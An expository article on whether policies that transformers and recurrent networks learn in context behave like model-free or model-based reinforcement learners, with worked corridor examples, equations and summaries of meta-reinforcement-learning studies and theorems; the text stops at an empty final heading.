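# Are policies learned in context model-free, model-based or neither?

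## The two kinds of reinforcement learning, and learning within the context

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards instead of worked examples. Researchers usually divide its methods into two kinds. Model-free methods learn from experience how good states or actions are, or simply which actions to favour. Model-based methods learn which state follows from which action and use that knowledge to work out what to do. The distinction has a long history in psychology as the contrast between habit and goal-directed action. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace it to Edward Tolman, who argued that rats form a map of a maze rather than just learning a chain of responses.

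Policies that neural networks learn in context are harder to classify. A network trained on many related tasks can learn a new one while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. All the learning then happens in how the network processes its input, which contains a record of the agent's actions and their results. An in-context learned policy is a way of choosing actions that the network derives from this record. Nobody wrote the learning algorithm behind such a policy, so there is no source code that would show whether it is model-free, model-based or something else, and researchers disagree about the answer.

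### States, values and the temporal-difference error

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The probability of each next state, $p(s'|s,a)$, depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later reward count for less: a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its size. The value of a state is the discounted future reward expected from it,

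$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s\right],$$

and the value of an action in a state, $Q(s,a)$, is the same expectation with the first action set to $a$. Value and reward can come apart. As Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a state that always yields little reward may still have a high value, because states with high rewards regularly follow it.

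For example, a corridor has three rooms, A, B and C, with a goal at the far end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, nothing else is rewarded, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. Room C is one step from the goal, so its value is 0.8. B has a value of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and A has a value of 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512.

An agent can learn these numbers without knowing how the rooms connect. True values satisfy a consistency condition: the value of a state equals the reward there plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, on average. Temporal-difference (TD) learning treats any violation of this condition as an error to reduce. The TD error is the gap between a stored value and the better estimate available one step later, and the learner corrects the stored value by a fraction $\alpha$ of it, the learning rate:

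$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s), \qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\delta.$$

Suppose the learner starts with zeros everywhere, has a learning rate of 0.1 and walks from A to the goal. The steps from A to B and from B to C each produce an error of 0.8 × 0 − 0 = 0. The last step, from C to the goal, produces an error of 0.8 × 1 − 0 = 0.8, which raises C's value to 0.08. B's value begins to change on the second walk, because C's value is no longer zero, and A's value begins to change on the third.

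| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.512 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| TD learner, after one walk | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| TD learner, after two walks | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.152 |
| TD learner, after three walks | 0.0005 | 0.0179 | 0.2168 |

State values alone do not pick an action, however. To move towards the better neighbouring room, the agent has to know which action leads there. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, makes this explicit: an agent that stores only state values needs a one-step model of the world to choose. Q-learning removes the need by storing a value for every action in every state,

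$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right],$$

after which choosing means looking up the largest number. This is the standard example of a model-free method. In general, model-free learning means learning values or action tendencies from experience without using a transition model.

### Transition models and planning

A transition model is stored knowledge of which state follows from which action in which state. Sutton and Barto use the word planning for any method that settles what to do by looking at situations that might arise, before the agent has lived through them. Model-based methods are those that choose actions, or compute values, with the help of a model. The classic procedure is value iteration. Writing $\hat p$ for the model's estimated probabilities, the planner applies

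$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\sum_{s',r}\hat p(s',r|s,a)\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

to every state and action, again and again, until the numbers stop changing.

The expression in brackets is nearly the same as the one in Q-learning. Sutton and Barto also give a version that draws a single next state from the model and then applies the Q-learning update unchanged. So the source of the next state, rather than the form of the update, distinguishes the two kinds. A model-free learner gets the next state from the world when it happens to pass through, while a model-based learner can consult a model about any room at any time. A learner that stores values is not necessarily model-free, since value iteration also produces a table of values.

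In the corridor, a planner needs only one successful walk to store that A leads to B, B to C and C to the goal. If it then works backwards from the goal, it can compute the values of C, B and A as 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 in a single sweep. Sweeping in the order A, B, C takes three passes, but neither order requires any more walking.

Suppose the passage between B and C closes after both learners have the right values, and that a longer route through three other rooms also leads from A to the goal. The planner only has to register that going forward from B no longer leads to C. If its model contains the longer route, a single recalculation changes its choice at A, where the detour is worth 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A Q-learner has only values to correct. When it tries the closed passage it stays in B, so its first error is 0.8 × 0.64 − 0.64 = −0.128, and it lowers the stored value by a tenth of that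 amount. Each failed attempt leaves 98 per cent of the stored value in place. Turning back has a stored value of 0.41, so an agent that always takes the best-valued action tries the closed passage 23 times before turning back looks better. Even then, its preference at A for the way to B is unchanged, and only more visits will weaken it.

The same contrast appears when the value of the goal changes but the layout stays the same. In Dolan and Dayan's account, model-free control uses cached values to choose actions with little computation. These values reflect past rewards, and the agent can revise them only through direct experience. Model-based control adapts immediately but needs more computation at the moment of choice, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Jensen ran both kinds in a small grid world and found that the model-based agent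 needed fewer episodes to learn a good policy but far more computing time per episode. Many planners combine the two kinds in one decision by searching a few steps ahead and then using a cached value for whatever lies beyond.

### Methods that fit the split badly

Policy-gradient methods are model-free and can do without values altogether. They adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The basic version, REINFORCE, changes the parameters after an episode in proportion to

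$$\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward that the agent actually collected from step $t$ onwards. The transition probabilities drop out of the derivation, because they do not depend on $\theta$, and so the learner never has to estimate them. After one successful walk down the corridor, REINFORCE strengthens the tendency to go forward in all three rooms, with weights of 0.512, 0.64 and 0.8. The slow creep of value from C back to A is therefore a mark of one-step TD learning and not of model-free learning as such. It also follows that a failure to find values inside a network would not show that the network is not a model-free learner. Values often come back in as an aid. Actor-critic methods train a value estimate alongside the policy, commonly putting the TD error $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ in place of $R_t$, which makes the updates less noisy.

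A second complication concerns the time at which an agent uses its model. In decision-time planning it works out consequences with the model at the moment of choice. In background planning it uses the model before the moment of choice and stores the result for later. Among decision-time planners *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero, a program that plans with a model it has learned itself. The standard background planner is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991. A Dyna agent records each real transition. Between real steps it picks recorded states and actions, asks the model for the reward $\hat r$ and next state $\hat s'$, and applies the ordinary Q-learning update to them:

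$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\hat r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

After one walk down the corridor, such an agent can stand still and replay the three transitions until its values approach 0.512, 0.64 and 0.8. When it next has to move, it only looks up a value, as a Q-learner would. After the passage closes, a decision-time planner uses the corrected model at its next choice, while a Dyna agent keeps choosing by its old values until enough replays have carried the correction back to A.

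Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that decision-time planning does worse than background planning in their classical forms, but as well or better in their modern forms, both when the agent learns while it plans and when it has to transfer to a new task. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), decision-time planning in the usual reinforcement learning sense requires an agent to interact with an explicit world model. The paper's own working definition does not include this requirement.

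The definition of a model is also imprecise. The model in Dyna can be a learned function that predicts next states, but Jensen notes that it can equally be a memory buffer of past transitions. Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games from the screen, train on such a buffer, but researchers class them as model-free. An in-context learner also has a list of past transitions in its input, so whether that list amounts to a transition model must depend on what the network does with it.

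The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, sits between the two kinds by construction. It is a stored table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state from each other state, with later visits discounted:

$$M^\pi_{ss'}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p_\pi(s_t=s'\mid s_0=s), \qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi_{ss'}\,r(s').$$

The agent can learn the table by a TD rule of its own, in which expected visits take the place of reward. On moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ it updates the entry for every state $s'$:

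$$M_{s_t s'}\leftarrow M_{s_t s'}+\alpha\left[\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')+\gamma M_{s_{t+1}s'}-M_{s_t s'}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. In the corridor, the row for A contains 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.64 for C and 0.512 for the goal. If the goal's worth doubles, the agent can compute A's new value, 1.024, with one multiplication, without searching or walking the corridor again. If the passage from B to C closes, the table is wrong, and it has no separate entry for that step that the agent could delete. The agent has to relearn the affected rows from experience, much as a Q-learner relearns its values.

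The table also depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. In one of Jensen's simulations, an agent had learned to turn right at the start. Jensen then placed a large reward in a left-hand corner that this policy almost never reached, and updated the agent's reward function. The agent kept turning right because its table held almost no expected visits to that corner. A planner that knew the transitions would have found the reward. So an agent that adapts at once to a new reward may be planning or may be multiplying the rewards by a stored table. Only changing the layout, or placing a reward where the old policy rarely went, distinguishes the two.

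### The outer loop and the inner loop

Training a network to learn in context involves two learning processes, one inside the other. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function $f$ that takes in the data collected so far and puts out a policy. Engineers ordinarily write $f$ by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning, a slow process learns it. The outer loop is this slow training, which sets the weights $\theta$ over many tasks drawn from a distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$. The inner loop is the fast learning $f_\theta$ that then happens within one task without changing the weights. The stretch of time that the agent spends on one task is a trial, and a trial may contain several episodes, each starting afresh in the same environment. The outer loop looks for the weights that maximize

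$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_H}\left[\sum_{k=K+1}^{H}G(\tau_k)\right],$$

where $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_H$ are the episodes that the agent goes through in task $\mathcal{M}$ while $f_\theta$ supplies its policy, $G(\tau_k)$ is the discounted reward of episode $k$, $H$ is the number of episodes in the trial and $K$ is the number of early episodes that do not count. With $K$ at zero the agent has to earn from the first step. With a larger $K$ it may explore at no cost. Beck and colleagues' definition also covers inner loops that do rewrite some parameters of the policy. The in-context case is the one in which the inner loop lives wholly in the network's activity.

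In many such systems the outer loop is a model-free method, typically a policy gradient, and it is tempting to conclude that the inner loop must be model-free too. That does not follow. The outer loop's update has the same form as REINFORCE, except that the policy now takes in the whole history $h_t$ of the trial:

$$\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|h_t).$$

This update is model-free because it estimates no transition probabilities, but it doesn't restrict how $\pi_\theta$ gets from the history to an action. A large enough network could collect the transitions in $h_t$, run a few rounds of value iteration over them and output the best action. It could also keep running value estimates and correct them with TD errors, or exploit some regularity of the training tasks without doing either. The outer loop favours whichever of these earns the most reward over a trial, if training finds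 it.

If training used thousands of buildings, with three episodes in each, a network that needed 23 collisions to give up on a closed passage would get very little reward, so training would favour something faster. The tasks determine how fast the inner loop has to be and which shortcuts it can use. The inference also fails in the other direction, because an outer loop that used a model could produce an inner loop that caches values.

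### Three training recipes

Two groups published the first method, recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, within days of each other in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a vector of activity called its hidden state from each step to the next. At every step the network received the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag for the end of an episode. They kept the hidden state across episodes within a trial and reset it between trials, so it had to hold whatever the network had learned about a task. The outer loop, a policy-gradient method, maximized reward over the whole trial.

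Duan and colleagues compared the trained networks with hand-designed algorithms on new problems. One set consisted of random environments with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes the network collected 156.2 points on average, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. Over 100 episodes it fell behind, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. Several of the hand-designed methods estimate the transition probabilities and solve the resulting model, but the network's similar scores do not show that it does the same. Duan and colleagues suspect that it gained its early lead by exploiting sooner, before there was enough data to estimate the whole environment.

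Their results also show a limit of the outer loop. On bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown chances of reward, the network did worse than the best method when there were 50 arms and 500 pulls. When the experimenters trained the same architecture to imitate that method, it matched the method's performance. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had not found it.

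Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, used a similar network and an actor-critic outer loop. They trained the network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights. On new bandits it did better than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal there. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it performed at chance, as it should if it learns through those inputs. They describe the result as a second reinforcement learning procedure that can differ "in arbitrary ways" from the one that trained the network. They also tested such a network on the two-step task, a choice experiment that psychologists use to distinguish model-free from model-based learning by behaviour.

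The later recipes use transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer receives the record as a sequence of tokens and turns each one into a vector, rather than compressing the whole past into one running vector. A memory token represents a past transition, which consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Some designs spread one transition over several tokens. The query token represents the state in which the agent must now act.

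Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, every token $i$ produces a vector $q_i$, which the network compares with a vector $k_j$ from every token $j$ that token $i$ can read. A softmax turns the scores $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the vectors, into positive weights that sum to one. Token $i$ then receives the average of those tokens' contents under these weights. Attention is causal when each token can read only itself and the tokens before it. If the query token comes last, it can read every memory token, but no memory token can read it, so the memory tokens' computations cannot use information about where the agent is now. The timing of those computations resembles background planning, while work done at the query token resembles decision-time planning.

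Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a causal transformer on the records of other agents learning. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved the entire history, from the first fumbling episodes to the last good ones. The transformer then learned to predict each next action from the history before it, by minimizing

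$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_n\sum_t\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $n$ runs over the tasks and $o_t$ is the current observation. The context has to span several episodes. Within one episode the source agent hardly changes, but across episodes it gets better, so accurate prediction means predicting an improvement on the behaviour in view. At test time the transformer starts on a new task with an empty context, acts, and adds what happens to its own input.

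The trained networks improved by trial and error in several environments, including the Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid where the agent sees its own coordinates and must find an invisible goal. Laskin and colleagues also trained a comparison network only on expert records. It did poorly on their bandit problems, which supports their view that the training data must show learning in progress.

Some of the source algorithms, such as an actor-critic and a deep Q-network, were model-free, but a transformer trained to imitate them may not be. The training loss depends only on which actions the transformer predicts, so it may compute the same actions in a different way. It did not copy its source exactly, since it learned new tasks from less data than the algorithm it had imitated.

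Decision-pretraining dispenses with the learning histories. For each training task, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, collected a dataset $D$ of transitions, which might come from random wandering, and drew a separate query state. The label was the optimal action $a^\star$ in that state. The transformer learned to predict it from every partial dataset $D_j$, the first $j$ transitions, by minimizing

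$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j}-\log M_\theta\left(a^\star\mid s_{\text{query}},D_j\right)\right].$$

The network receives a record of exploration and must produce the best action, although the record may contain no good behaviour to copy. The outer loop here is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, so it cannot be used to classify the inner loop as model-free or model-based. Training on actions from a separately trained model-free agent worked nearly as well as training on optimal actions.

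In a 10 × 10 Dark Room with goals that the network had not seen in training, random datasets had an average return of 1.1, and the network achieved a return of 61.5 using them as context. Whenever the dataset contained a transition into the goal, the agent took a direct path there. This does not require a transition model learned in context, even though it resembles planning, because the grid is the same in every task and only the goal moves. The network can learn the layout in its weights during training, so it needs only the goal's coordinates from the context to head straight there across the open room. A test of planning would need tasks in which the layout changes too.

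Lee and colleagues also proved that if the network fits its training distribution exactly, and the training is slightly modified, its behaviour in a new task has the same distribution as posterior sampling. Posterior sampling keeps a probability for every task compatible with the data so far, draws one task at random and follows the optimal policy for it. In its hand-built form it is model-based, because it draws a complete set of transition probabilities and solves for the best policy. But the theorem equates only distributions over trajectories, and different computations can produce the same trajectories, so a network that meets the theorem's conditions need not contain a transition model or solve for a policy when it chooses an action.

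## Theory: which learning algorithms a transformer can run in context

A transformer can implement both model-free and model-based learners. Theorists have shown this by choosing a network's weights by hand and proving that the network then runs a specific learning algorithm on whatever record appears in its input. Some have also examined whether training produces such weights.

### Temporal-difference learning, one update per layer

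Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave a construction for TD learning. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so that a token receives the sum of other tokens' contents weighted by the raw scores, and a score can be negative. A feature vector $\phi(s)$ describes each state, and the estimated value of a state is $w\cdot\phi(s)$ for some weight vector $w$. Memory token $j$ holds the features $\phi_j$ of a state, the discounted features $\gamma\phi_{j+1}$ of the next state, and the reward $R_{j+1}$. The query token holds the features of the state in question, followed by zeros. With $n$ memory tokens, the network's output after $L$ layers is exactly $w_L\cdot\phi(s)$, where $w_0=0$ and

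$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1}+\gamma\, w_l\cdot\phi_{j+1}-w_l\cdot\phi_j\right)\phi_j .$$

The expression in brackets is the TD error, so each layer performs one TD update on all the recorded transitions at once.

The work happens in the last entry of each token, $y_j$. In a memory token this entry starts as the reward, which is also the TD error when all values are zero. Each layer then changes it by

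$$y_i\leftarrow y_i-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j} y_j\;\phi_j\cdot(\phi_i-\gamma\phi_{i+1}).$$

After every layer, $y_i$ is again the TD error of its transition under the improved values, though no token contains $w$ itself. The query token follows the same rule without a next state, and its last entry is minus the estimated value.

In the earlier corridor example, rooms A, B and C now each have a separate feature, and the context contains one successful walk. If the goal's reward of 1 counts as 0.8 on the step that reaches it, the last entries of the three memory tokens are 0, 0 and 0.8. With $\alpha/n$ = 0.1, the first layer reduces the entry in C's token by a tenth, to 0.72. B's token, whose next room is C, gains 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, and A's token stays at 0. A query about room C receives −0.08, which the network outputs as a value of 0.08. A query about B would give 0.0064 after the second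 layer, and a query about A would give 0.0005 after the third. The ordinary TD learner reached these numbers after one, two and three walks, while the network needs only one walk because each layer processes it again.

With $\alpha/n$ equal to 1, three layers produce the true values 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, just as a planner's sweep does. The agreement is not special to corridors. When every state has its own feature, the updates come to rest only where the errors at each state sum to zero, which means

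$$V(s)=\hat r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s)\,V(s'),$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ are the average rewards and transition frequencies in the record. A planner that estimated a model from this record and used it to evaluate the same policy would solve the same equation. The construction counts as model-free because it never computes $\hat p$ and only corrects values with stored transitions. The line is thin: Dyna and deep Q-networks replay stored transitions too, and fall on opposite sides of it. With enough layers, then, the values alone cannot show which kind of learner produced them.

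Wang and colleagues also found that training can arrive at these weights. They trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, to estimate state values in 4,000 randomly generated chain environments. They trained it only to make good estimates and let every entry of the weight matrices change. Averaged over 30 runs, the matrices ended up close to the hand-built ones, apart from a scaling factor. The same architecture can run the residual gradient method, a relative of TD learning, but training did not produce it. TD learning did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features stayed fixed throughout training, so the tasks had to vary enough. Experiments with softmax attention and with a pole-balancing task led to the same overall conclusion.

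Their theorem about training is weaker than the experiments. It covers only a single layer, and it shows that once the weights enter a certain set during training they stay in it, but not that they enter it. A single layer is also a degenerate case. It starts from values of zero, so every TD error equals the reward, and its one update adds up rewards by state without passing value between states. All these results are about policy evaluation, in which the network estimates values under a fixed policy and chooses no actions.

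### SARSA and actor-critic

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extended the approach to algorithms that improve a policy. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but its target uses the action that the agent actually took next instead of the best one:

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\left[r_{i+1}+\gamma\,w\cdot\phi(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})-w\cdot\phi(s_i,a_i)\right]\phi(s_i,a_i).$$

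Liang and Lai proved that a single linear-attention layer can carry out this update exactly, and that with different weights it can carry out an actor-critic update. The input contains $w$ in a separate token, and the output is the new $w$. A program outside the transformer turns $w$ into a policy, collects more experience and assembles the next input. The transformer therefore supplies the learning rule, while the program stores the values and picks the actions. For the actor-critic update, the input also includes the gradient of the log-probability of each action, computed in advance. When Liang and Lai replaced these gradients with raw policy features, the trained transformer no longer recovered the exact policy update.

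They also proved that training converges under certain conditions. The loss is the squared distance between the transformer's output and the update that SARSA would make, and training follows gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Features, rewards and value weights must be bounded. Across the training tasks, the value weights, the recorded transitions and the transitions weighted by their TD errors must each vary in every direction. Errors in the transformer's two weight matrices must not nearly cancel each other in the output. The transformer's weights must also start close to a correct solution, with certain blocks at zero. The loss then shrinks exponentially, and the transformer's weights converge to one of the correct solutions, which differ only in scale.

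In experiments, the relevant blocks started from small random values. After training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, they had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the construction. On 100 new tasks, the transformer's returns closely followed those of the algorithms it had imitated. With nonlinear attention, a transformer with two ReLU heads matched SARSA, but single-head ReLU and softmax versions fell short. Since the training target was SARSA's own update, these results show that gradient descent can recover a rule from examples of it, but they give no reason to expect SARSA in a network trained only on reward.

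### Planning with an estimated model

On the model-based side, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, built a transformer that runs UCB-VI, a form of value iteration with a bonus for actions that the agent has seldom tried. Episodes have $H$ steps. For each step $h$, the algorithm counts how often each transition occurred and estimates

$$\hat P_h(s'|s,a)=\frac{N_h(s,a,s')}{\max(1,N_h(s,a))}.$$

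It then works backwards from the end of the episode, with $\hat V_{H+1}=0$:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\;r_h(s,a)+b_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'|s,a)\hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big\},\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a).$$

The bonus $b_h$ shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. The version in the theorem chooses actions at random, strongly favoring those with high $\hat Q$, and the transformer's action probabilities exactly match the algorithm's.

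The network has $2H+8$ layers. Four collect the counts, one divides them to obtain $\hat P$, $2H$ run value iteration at two layers per step, and three read out the values of the actions in the current state. All of this happens in the token for the current state, so the timing matches decision-time planning. That token has to hold the whole estimated model, so its size grows in proportion to $HS^2A$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. For ten states, five actions and ten-step episodes, $HS^2A$ is 5,000 and the network has 28 layers. The attention uses ReLU instead of softmax, which Lin and colleagues chose for technical reasons.

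Engineers can also build a model-based learner by giving the transformer an explicit second job. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, trained one transformer both to imitate a learning algorithm and to predict the results of actions. Their loss adds to the usual imitation loss the term

$$-\sum_{t}\log g_\theta\left(r_t,\,o_{t+1},\,R_t\mid o_t,a_t,h_{t-1}\right),$$

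where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $R_t$ the total reward still to come in the episode. To act, the system samples several candidate actions from the transformer, asks it for their results, samples further actions from the predicted observations, and keeps the most promising sequences. It ranks each sequence by the predicted rewards along it plus the predicted remainder, and executes the first action of the best one.

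One of their test environments, a version of the Dark Room, requires the model to learn in context. Each task assigns the five actions to the five effects in a different order. There are 120 such orders, and the agent meets new ones at test time, so it has to work out from its own record what each action does. Across this and other environments, including simulated robot arms, Son and colleagues report better performance with far fewer interactions than the same kinds of transformer without planning. They call those transformers "model-free", which describes a design with no explicit model or search, not necessarily what the networks compute. In their own system, hand-written code performs the search, so the results show that a transformer can learn transitions in context well enough to plan with. It remains open whether a transformer trained only on actions or rewards would build such a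 model and search it by itself.

### One theorem for both kinds

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, proved a result that covers both kinds at once. They describe an interactive learner by a state $s_t$, which here means whatever the learner remembers, a rule $U_t$ for updating it and a rule $G_t$ for choosing actions:

$$a_t\sim G_t(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=U_t(s_t,a_t,x_t),$$

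where $x_t$ is what the environment returns. For Q-learning, $s_t$ is the table of action values and the current observation. For planning with a learned model, it contains transition counts, estimated probabilities and average rewards, and $G_t$ does the planning.

The theorem assumes that the number of interactions $H$ is fixed, that the set of actions is finite, and that records, actions and remembered states are vectors of fixed size and bounded range. The algorithm's rules must be Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in their input, and feed-forward networks must be able to approximate them. The algorithm must choose actions by a softmax, so a rule that always takes the best action has to be softened. Under these assumptions, for every $\epsilon>0$ there is a causal transformer with fixed weights and depth at most of order $H$ whose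 action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the algorithm's in total variation after every permitted history. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

The proof gives each interaction a workspace token. In every layer, three attention heads bring the latest record, the last action and the previous remembered state to that token, and a feed-forward network applies the update. Each layer completes one state, in order, so the depth grows with $H$. Some algorithms, such as counting rewards and Bayesian updating, need only three layers however long the interaction is, because their memory depends on a sum over the record, which attention can compute in one step. Q-learning generally needs more, since each update uses the table produced by the previous one.

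The theorem is limited evidence in the dispute because it is so broad. Wu and colleagues point out that any policy over a finite number of steps fits their scheme if the remembered state is the entire history. The bound also applies only to the number of layers, not to the size of the feed-forward networks, which may have to be very large when $G_t$ includes a long planning computation.

They then trained transformers on the action probabilities of three algorithms. Bayesian dynamic programming chooses which diagnostic tools to consult before guessing a hidden answer. UCB chooses among bandit arms by average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Q-learning acts in random environments with five states and three actions. After training, they fitted a linear probe, which is a linear predictor, to the transformers' internal activity to try to recover the memory that each algorithm would have had.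 The probe's error is in standard deviations, so an error of 1 is about as bad as always guessing the mean.

| Algorithm | Difference in action probabilities (untrained network) | Probe error (untrained network) | Added difference on longer interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian dynamic programming | 0.018 (0.760) | 0.013 (1.000) | 0.013 |
| UCB | 0.009 (0.490) | 0.006 (1.000) | 0.010 |
| Q-learning | 0.016 (0.408) | 0.011 (0.895) | 0.051 |

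Q-learning degraded most when interactions ran longer than in training, as one would expect if the network had to carry out its updates in sequence. The experiments do not test planning with a learned model. Bayesian dynamic programming involves planning, but its input states how reliable each tool is, so the network did not have to learn a model from experience. Wu and colleagues also use a behavioural test to find the closest match among several candidate algorithms, but they caution that neither this test nor the probes identify a unique internal algorithm.

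### Why training on the best action leaves the algorithm open

Decision-pretraining, in which a transformer learns to predict the optimal action from a record $D$ and a query state, makes the gap between actions and algorithms especially clear. The prediction loss is lowest when the network outputs

$$M_\theta(a\mid s,D)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^\star_\tau(a\mid s),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the possible tasks and $\pi^\star_\tau$ is the best policy for task $\tau$. This is the probability, given the record, that $a$ is the best action. Posterior sampling reaches the same probability by first drawing a task from $P(\tau\mid D)$, but nothing in the loss requires the drawing.

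In the Dark Room, for example, suppose the record has ruled out 60 of the 100 possible goals and moving right is the best action for 30 of the remaining 40. A posterior sampler picks one of the 40 goals, solves for the best route and moves right with probability 0.75. A network can output 0.75 directly by comparing the positions of the remaining goals with the agent's. Lee and colleagues therefore describe decision-pretraining as "shortcutting" the sampling procedure.

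When an episode has several steps, matching posterior sampling requires a change to training. Posterior sampling keeps its chosen task for a whole episode, so an agent that has picked a goal on the left keeps going left. A network that sampled each action independently could turn back after one step. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues' theorem assumes a modified form of training in which the network also receives earlier states from the episode, each labelled with the best action for the task. When the network is deployed, the actions it took in those states replace the labels. An earlier move left is then evidence that the goal is on the left, so the network's later actions agree with its first. Lee and colleagues' experiments left out this addition, and without it the network only approximates posterior sampling when an episode has more than one step.

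How the training records were collected doesn't affect the target either. Lee and colleagues proved that two sets of records lead to the same predictions if they cover the same possibilities and if, in both, actions depended only on what the data collector had observed. For example, one set could come from a model-free policy-gradient learner and the other from posterior sampling. The result fails for records that include expert actions based on hidden knowledge of the task, because those actions are evidence about the task.

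Lin and colleagues proved more generally that, with enough data and an architecture able to represent the target, supervised training yields the expert's average action probabilities given the record. The result is posterior sampling if the expert knows the best action, and the expert's own behaviour if the expert is a learning algorithm. Again, only the actions have to match, so a transformer that imitates UCB-VI perfectly need not contain the counts and value iteration used in their own construction.

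### Beliefs about the task

Training on reward aims at a different policy, the one that earns the most on average over the family of tasks. This policy needs the history only for what it reveals about the present task. Mikulik and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, and Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, both analysed meta-trained agents from this point of view. A belief is a probability for each task $\mathcal{M}$, which Bayes' rule computes from the history $h$:

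$$b(\mathcal{M}\mid h)\;\propto\;p(\mathcal{M})\prod_t p_{\mathcal{M}}(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The agent's own action probabilities cancel out because they depend on the history and not on the hidden task. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same current state and the same number of remaining steps, every plan has the same expected return after both, so an optimal agent can act the same way. An optimal in-context learner therefore has to keep track of the belief, or at least the parts that affect the best action.

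When tasks differ in their transitions, an agent's belief about which task it faces contains information about transitions, but the agent can use this belief without planning. If a passage is open in half of the training buildings and closed in the other half, and nothing else varies, the belief is a single number, the probability that the passage is open. The outer loop can store in the weights which way to go for each range of that number. This is a latent-state strategy, in which the agent infers which of a few hidden situations holds and follows a fixed rule for each. With 20 passages that open and close independently, there are more than a million layouts, and it becomes implausible that the weights store a separate rule for each. The network then needs some computation that generalises across layouts. This could be planning, iterating over values with stored transitions, or an approximate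 rule that works on most layouts.

Wu and colleagues' experiments illustrate that networks can encode similar beliefs but use them differently. In the tool-choice task, a linear probe recovered the belief about the hidden answer almost equally well from networks trained on the final outcome (error 0.021) and networks trained on a score for immediate progress (error 0.024). The two groups used this belief to make different choices.

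### From possible weights to trained ones
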